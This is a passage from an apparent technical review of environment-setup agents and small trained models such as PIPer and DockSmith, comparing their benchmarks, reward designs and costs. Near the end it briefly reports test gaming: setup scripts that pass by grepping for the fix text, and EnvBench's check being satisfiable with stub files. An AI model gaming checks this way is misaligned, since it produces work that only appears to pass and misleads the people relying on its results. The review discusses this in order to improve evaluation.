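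2. It runs the commands in a clean container. If something fails, the model reads the relevant part of the error message and changes the commands, up to four times.
3. The model judges whether the setup worked. If it says yes, an ordinary program counts the test results and accepts the setup only if at least 95% of the tests pass.

With GPT-4o-mini, the study's default model, SetUpAgent produced a working setup for 44 of 154 applications (28.6%) and 514 of 2,377 packages (21.6%). It could then reuse the commands from one version of a project for other versions, and doing so succeeded on 58.5% of the individual tasks for SWA-Bench and 71.5% for SWEE-Bench.

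SetUpAgent set up only 11 of the applications when it didn't correct its commands after errors. It set up 33 when it took instructions only from continuous integration files, and 15 when it used only text files. Vergopoulos and colleagues didn't include a version without the date limit in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the limit contributes.

SWE-rebench deals with drift mainly by saving the exact version of every installed package after a successful setup, so that others can recreate the environment later. It groups tasks by project version and prepares one environment for each group, based on the most recent commit. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes up to three recipes per task and corrects them if they fail.

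This protects against drift after the recipe is written, but not before. SWE-rebench doesn't describe any limit on package release dates. If a project from 2019 doesn't specify its versions, the first installation may therefore bring in packages from 2025, and the model has to fix any incompatibilities. SWE-rebench found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of its repositories. SetUpAgent's rates are similar, but the two studies used different models, repositories and success tests, so they don't show which method handles drift better.

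In a test on 18 SWE-bench tasks, SWE-rebench's method set up 6 with one recipe per task, 8 with three and 9 with ten. An agent that could work directly in the container set up 8 in one attempt. Badertdinov and colleagues chose the recipe method because the agent needed much more computing power.

SWE-rebench also keeps local copies, called mirrors, of popular packages from PyPI and for Ubuntu's apt, mainly for speed. A mirror can also hold a snapshot of the package index from a certain date, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes routing requests to selected snapshots. This routing also required making the machine trust the researchers' own security certificate and configuring the package managers to accept it. Without that step, an agent may be unable to use a working mirror, much like the agents in Matter's fourth repository.

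A date limit on PyPI applies only to Python packages. System packages still come from today's servers unless they are also installed from a snapshot. The limit also excludes later security fixes, which matters if someone wants to use the software for real work.

### Do compact models depend more on looking things up?

Nobody appears to have measured how the effect of internet access on environment setup changes with model size. An experiment to measure this would test small and large models on the same repositories and with the same scaffold, with full access, with only a mirror, and with no connection but the necessary packages on disk. SetUpAgent's results with and without web browsing can't be used to measure this effect because they come from two benchmarks with different types of projects.

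Only weak evidence suggests that reading the web would help. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five of SetUpAgent's failures on applications and found that the installation instructions were at least two links away in four of them. But all five also had build errors, and some needed Docker, which SetUpAgent doesn't support, so better browsing might not have been enough.

In the closest experiment, Bartlett and colleagues ran PLLM with and without lists of PyPI releases. PLLM could download packages in both conditions, and each model tried to repair the same 422 files five times.

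| Model | Average repaired without lists | Average repaired with lists | Repaired in all five runs, without and with lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 111 | 197 | 49 and 103 |
| Mistral | 106 | 194 | 53 and 122 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 164 | 166 | 75 and 80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 171 | 203 | 119 and 166 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 207 | 187 | 165 and 146 |

The lists made Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 9B more successful and more consistent, but the largest model did worse with them. Part of the gain may come from another step, because whenever PLLM used the lists, it also searched the file for imports that the model had missed. The prompt with lists also asked the model to spread its choices across the available versions, which could hurt a model that already knew a good version.

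Compact models may depend more on lookup than larger ones because they store fewer facts about packages in their parameters. Setup requires many such facts, including which package provides the module `cv2` (opencv-python) and which release of a library was the last to support Python 3.8. The difference between the two Gemma models fits this hypothesis, as does the finding that smaller models generate names of nonexistent packages more often.

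DeepSeek-R1 8B fits less well, because it gained almost nothing from the lists. DeepSeek built the version released in January 2025 from Llama 3.1 8B, which gained nearly the most. If Bartlett and colleagues used that version, the two models would be the same size and have much the same stored knowledge, so the difference would have to come from DeepSeek's additional training in reasoning.

The hypothesis may also hold for only some kinds of lookup. A program can fetch a short list of versions and put it in the prompt, as PLLM does, or hide newer releases without involving the model. Reading the web is harder for a compact model because it has to choose a search term, judge whether a bug report describes the same problem, and adapt the solution.

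## Training a compact model for environment setup

Training changes the model itself, whereas a scaffold can only make better use of what the model already knows. The best-documented example for environment setup is PIPer, a version of Qwen3-8B that Kovrigin and colleagues trained to write no-feedback scripts. Of the 329 Python repositories in EnvBench, Qwen3-8B set up an average of 2.6 per run before training, and PIPer averaged 19, level with GPT-4o. The training combined imitation of a larger model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output.

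### Imitating scripts that ran

These repositories provide few good examples for training, because experts have written scripts for only 30 of them and even strong models rarely set one up. Kovrigin and colleagues therefore used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. They collected scripts generated by Qwen3-32B, discarded those that returned a non-zero exit code, and randomly chose 2,500 of the rest. These scripts cover 227 of the 228 training repositories, with a median of 11 scripts per repository.

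Each example pairs the usual prompt with Qwen3-32B's reply. Training adjusts Qwen3-8B's parameters to make it more likely to produce each successive token of that reply. Kovrigin and colleagues went through the examples five times on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics card, so training the model required much more powerful hardware than running it does.

The filter checked exit codes but not missing imports. On EnvBench, only about 13% of Qwen3-32B's finished scripts left no missing imports, so most of the 2,500 examples were probably incomplete setups. Qwen3-8B could still learn from them to write scripts that don't crash. After imitation alone, its crashes fell from 294 per run to 192, slightly below Qwen3-32B's 207. It could crash less often than its teacher because it was trained only on scripts that had run without crashing.

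### A reward based on predictions

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own scripts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The obvious way to score a script is to run it in a container and count the missing imports. Kovrigin and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of running so many containers, so they had GPT-4.1 predict the result instead. Its prompt contained the container's Dockerfile, a few graded examples, and guidelines based on the 40 GPT-4o scripts they had examined by hand. GPT-4.1 predicted the exit code and the number of missing imports, n, which determined the reward:

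- −1 if the reply contained no script
- 0 if GPT-4.1 predicted a non-zero exit code
- 1 − n/100 otherwise, but never below 0

A script that GPT-4.1 predicts will finish with 12 missing imports earns 1 − 12/100 = 0.88. With 100 or more predicted missing imports, it earns 0, the same as a crash.

This reward encourages the model to avoid crashes much more strongly than it encourages complete setups, although only complete setups pass the EnvBench test. Replacing a crash with a setup that lacks 12 packages raises the reward by 0.88, though both attempts fail the benchmark. Fixing the last missing import turns a failure into a success but adds only 0.01. Partial credit is still useful because Qwen3-8B succeeded on fewer than one in a hundred attempts before training, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

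According to the paper's main text, GPT-4.1 received comprehensive context for each repository, but the appendix lists no such context in the prompt and describes adding it as a variant that brought no noticeable improvement. If the appendix is right, GPT-4.1 had no information about which packages the code imports and was mostly judging whether a script looked sensible. An agent that could explore the repository was no better as a judge. This suggests that PIPer learned general habits, such as installing the test packages, more than how to work out what a particular repository needs. Kovrigin and colleagues don't report how often the predictions were right.

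### What each stage contributed

Kovrigin and colleagues tested each stage alone and both together. The table covers the 329 EnvBench repositories. The last column gives the estimated share of import problems removed by scripts that finished, with the same correction for crashes as in the earlier comparison of untrained models.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average successes per run | Successes within five attempts | Crashes per run | Import problems removed by finished scripts |
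|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 8 | 294 | 41% |
| Imitation only | 13.0 ± 1.0 | 25 | 192 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 11.8 ± 0.8 | 19 | 205 | 67% |
| Both (PIPer) | 19 ± 3 | 27 | 183 | 61% |

Either stage alone more than quadrupled the success rate. They seem to have helped in slightly different ways. Imitation prevented more crashes, while the scripts that finished after reinforcement learning were more complete. This fits how each stage was trained, since the imitated scripts only had to run, while the reward also took missing imports into account.

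Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the average number of repositories set up per attempt from 13 to 19, but the number set up at least once in five attempts rose only from 25 to 27. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent. On the repositories it could set up at all, the imitation-only version succeeded in about 2.6 of five attempts, compared with 3.5 for PIPer, which was trained with both methods. Anyone who can run five attempts and check them would therefore gain little from reinforcement learning.

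The ± figures describe variation between runs of the same trained model. Kovrigin and colleagues don't report repeating the training, which could produce a somewhat better or worse model each time.

### Repositories outside the training set

Kovrigin and colleagues trained PIPer on part of EnvBench, the benchmark they later used to test it, so its score could reflect memorised answers. To guard against this, they held 96 repositories out of training. They also tested the model on Repo2Run's 420 repositories, none of which are in EnvBench.

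| Version of Qwen3-8B | Held-out repositories, average per run | Held-out repositories, within five attempts | Repo2Run, within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.2 | 1 | 32 |
| Imitation only | 3.2 | 6 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.8 | 6 | 77 |
| Both (PIPer) | 5.2 | 6 | 103 |

Memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. PIPer set up 5.4% of the held-out repositories per run, compared with about 5.9% of the others, and GPT-4o had a similar gap (5.0% and 6.1%) without any training on this benchmark's rewards. The held-out results also confirm that the combined training mostly improved consistency, since the three trained versions each set up six repositories within five attempts.

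On Repo2Run, PIPer more than tripled the untrained model's score and came within three repositories of GPT-5, which succeeded on 106. This is good evidence that the training carries over to other projects and to a different measure of success, whether pytest can collect the tests. Imitation alone produced 98 successes, so it accounts for most of the gain.

PIPer was trained in the same prepared container that both benchmarks use. Learning what this container holds would raise the model's scores on both, so part of its advantage might disappear on a laptop with different software. Kovrigin and colleagues also don't report results for a 4-bit copy of the model, which many laptops would need.

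### The price comparison

JetBrains Research, which published PIPer, advertises it as matching GPT-4o's performance at a twenty-fifth of the cost. It lists $0.60 per million tokens for PIPer and the untrained Qwen3-8B, $2.00 for Qwen3-32B and $15.00 for GPT-4o. Kovrigin and colleagues took their prices from OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud on 22 September 2025, so the comparison reflects prices on that date.

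These prices cover only generated tokens. They exclude the prompt, which can be up to 30,000 tokens long, while the reply can have at most 4,096. The actual saving per repository therefore depends largely on the price of prompt tokens. The comparison also omits the cost of training, which includes about 2,900 predictions by GPT-4.1 for each reinforcement learning run.

Five attempts by PIPer set up more repositories than one attempt by GPT-5 (27 compared with 25), and Kovrigin and colleagues claim that the five attempts cost less than a fourteenth as much. Since their paper defines cost as the price per million generated tokens, this figure probably doesn't account for the number of attempts. With scripts of equal length, the saving would be closer to a factor of three, but it could be larger in practice because GPT-5 also generates reasoning tokens. PIPer has no price per token on a developer's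 own computer, so the comparison matters mainly to people who would rent a server.

### Interactive work got worse

Kovrigin and colleagues conclude that their training improved the model's general skill with a terminal as well as its ability to write setup scripts. They tested this on Terminal-Bench's 80 interactive tasks. Within ten attempts, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 8 tasks, the version trained only by reinforcement learning solved 9, the version trained only by imitation solved 2, and PIPer solved 4.

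These results don't support the conclusion. PIPer solved 4 tasks, while the model it started from solved 8. The only version that improved did so by a single task, which could easily be luck. PIPer's drop could also be partly chance, but both versions that had imitated Qwen3-32B did worse, and Kovrigin and colleagues acknowledge that imitation seems to hurt interactive work. The Repo2Run results are evidence for a narrower claim, that skill in writing setup scripts is transferable.

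The training examples may explain why imitation did harm. In all 2,500, the model receives a long description of a repository and replies with one complete script. No example includes a command's output or a decision based on it. A model trained this way may keep writing long scripts when the scaffold expects a short command, or ignore an error message because the examples never required it to respond to one.

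Reinforcement learning used the same kind of prompt but didn't have this effect, probably because the model learned from its own scripts. Imitation trained it to reproduce another model's wording token by token, which can change more of its behaviour. Kovrigin and colleagues cite earlier research in which imitation weakened a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks.

PIPer may therefore be a poor choice of model for an agent. Its EnvBench scores all come from scripts written without feedback, so they don't show whether it would also do worse than the untrained model in a setup scaffold. Running both models in EnvBench's Bash Agent would answer that question.

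### Training on records of interactive setup

Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun trained DockSmith on complete records of setup attempts, including commands, error logs and repairs. They started from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which is at the upper limit of what consumer hardware can run.

The records came from an automated system with four agents that inspect a repository, write a Dockerfile, write a test script and analyse failures. Zhang and colleagues ran it on tasks from a collection of about 200,000 code changes from more than 15,000 GitHub repositories in ten languages. They left out repositories that appear in their test benchmarks. They kept only attempts that succeeded when run, and discarded those with very many turns or repeated calls to the same agent.

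They also wanted more difficult examples, so they scored each Dockerfile as

0.5 × lines + 5 × RUN instructions + 3 × system packages

A RUN instruction executes a command while Docker builds the container. A Dockerfile with 40 non-empty lines, 8 RUN instructions and 10 system packages would score 20 for the lines, 40 for the instructions and 30 for the packages, for a total of 90. Zhang and colleagues used the scores to divide the examples into easy, medium and hard, and sampled them in a ratio of 1:2:2.

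DockSmith was then trained to imitate these records, without reinforcement learning. On Multi-Docker-Eval, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, its success rate rose from 19.5% to 39.7%, slightly above the 37.7% of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The rate rose from 23.9% to 51.3% for Python and from 6.7% to 41.1% for PHP, but stayed at 20.0% for C, perhaps because setting up C projects depends more on compilers and system libraries.

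Most of the gain probably came from imitating successful attempts rather than from choosing them carefully. In a separate experiment with equal amounts of training, a model trained on randomly chosen successful attempts reached a success rate of 32.2%. Filtering out repetitive attempts and favouring harder Dockerfiles raised it to 34.9%.

DockSmith also got stuck less often. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label the errors in each attempt, and the average number of errors per attempt fell from 11.8 to 6.7. Errors in which the model alternated between incompatible repairs fell by 60%. These labels are only a language model's judgement, but the large drop suggests training can reduce the loops that waste many of an agent's turns.

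However, learning from interactive records wasn't enough to produce a good general agent. A version trained only on Docker-building records scored 7.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark on which PIPer did badly, and 33.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added records of bug fixing, those scores rose to 10.1% and 47.5%, and the score on Multi-Docker-Eval rose by about one point. Training on other kinds of tasks therefore seems worthwhile even for a specialised setup model.

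Training on Docker-building records may also help with other tasks. Adding them to bug-fixing records raised the Terminal-Bench score by up to 3.4 percentage points. But some of that improvement may come from more training overall, since the amount of bug-fixing data stayed constant when the Docker-building records were added. The mixture used for the final DockSmith is also unclear, because the paper describes training it together with general coding records in one place and only on Docker-building records in another.

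### A larger builder, and one agent without training

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to build environments in bulk. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 40 gigabytes, too much for a consumer graphics card. They trained it with rejection sampling, in which a model attempts each task several times and the successful attempts become training data.

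In each task, the model has to set up a repository and write a script that fails on code with a bug and passes once the bug is fixed. A script could meet this requirement just by searching the source files for the text of the fix, so a language model inspects each script and rejects those that don't run the code. In the finished system, the trained model does this inspection itself. The trained model succeeded on 78.4% of 320 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 77.8%, a difference of two tasks that is better called a tie. On the Python tasks, the trained model scored lower, with 85.4% against 95.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

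HerAgent is a scaffold that runs general-purpose OpenAI models. Li and colleagues did not train a model for it, so its results are evidence about agent design. It is sometimes grouped with trained models, though. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that HerAgent and DockSmith treat environment setup as "a learning target".

The three trained models differ too much for a ranking, but the table shows what each one learned from.

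| Model | Total parameters | What it learned from | How training judged an attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPer | 8 billion | 2,500 scripts by a larger model, then its own scripts | Real exit codes, then predictions by GPT-4.1 | 0.8% to 5.8% on EnvBench |
| DockSmith | 30 billion | Records of interactive Docker building | Real builds and tests | 19.5% to 39.7% on Multi-Docker-Eval |
| SWE-Universe's builder | 80 billion | Records of interactive building | Real test runs and a check for cheating | 78.4% on its own benchmark |

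### Real outcomes or predicted ones

None of these studies compares real and predicted rewards on the same model and repositories. Kovrigin and colleagues expect that running the scripts would have worked better than predicting the results. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 can't account for package releases after its training, and its predictions may miss a system library that a real installation would fail without. DockSmith's larger gain doesn't confirm this, because DockSmith also used a larger model, interactive examples and a different benchmark. The comparison between PIPer's stages doesn't confirm it either. Imitation relied on real exit codes and did slightly better than reinforcement learning with predictions, but it also copied a stronger model.

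The main argument for predicting a script's result is that running the script takes more resources. According to JetBrains' *IdeGYM*, a system for managing disposable environments, reinforcement learning on coding tasks requires tens or hundreds of thousands of attempts, each in a clean environment. PIPer's training was much smaller, with 45 steps of 64 scripts each, or 2,880 scripts in total. Kovrigin and colleagues ran about 14,800 scripts in containers just to evaluate nine models on EnvBench, so the number of containers can't have been the whole problem. Waiting for them may have been a bigger problem, because at every step four H200 cards would have had to wait for the slowest of 64 installations.

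A model's predictions can also replace real command output. *SWE-World* (2026) does this for agents that fix bugs, with one model predicting how the environment responds and another scoring the finished attempt. The same method would be riskier for environment setup, where the response often depends on what is in a package index that day. A model trained on predicted pip output might learn to fix conflicts that don't exist.

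Running a setup script shows whether it worked only if the test that follows is reliable, and EnvBench's test can be passed with stub files. In SWE-Universe, the cheating scripts passed when run, and only the separate check caught them. A good training signal for setup would probably require running the project's tests as well as the script.

### How much PIPer still fails to set up

Even after training, PIPer sets up only 19 of the 329 EnvBench repositories (5.8%) in an average run. Of its other scripts, 183 crash and 127 finish but leave imports missing. Over five attempts, it sets up a total of 27 repositories. Experts succeeded on about two thirds of a sample of repositories.

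More training of the same kind may not help much, because PIPer is already close to much stronger models that also have to write the script in one go. Li and colleagues report that, within five attempts, PIPer set up 8 of 96 EnvBench repositories and GPT-5 set up 9. Kovrigin and colleagues report 6 and 10 for the same 96. On 122 repositories from Repo2Run, PIPer set up 28 and GPT-5 set up 30. GPT-5 set up 110 of the same 122 inside HerAgent, where it could run commands and repair its script, though under a somewhat different test.

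A later experiment with HerAgent also shows the limits of treating setup as a single script. Li and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4 on 54 tasks from SetupBench. The agent succeeded on 46.3% of them when it had to rewrite the whole script after each failure, and on 90.7% when it could divide the setup into stages and repair them separately. On Repo2Run's benchmark, about two-thirds of HerAgent's successful runs needed repair.

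The natural next experiment is to combine the two approaches by training an 8-billion-parameter model on records of interactive setup, as Zhang and colleagues did with DockSmith, a model almost four times as large. Because the prompts would be longer, training would take more compute than PIPer's did, and the model would need more memory when it runs. DockSmith still failed on 60% of Multi-Docker-Eval's tasks, which limits what to expect from a smaller model trained this way.
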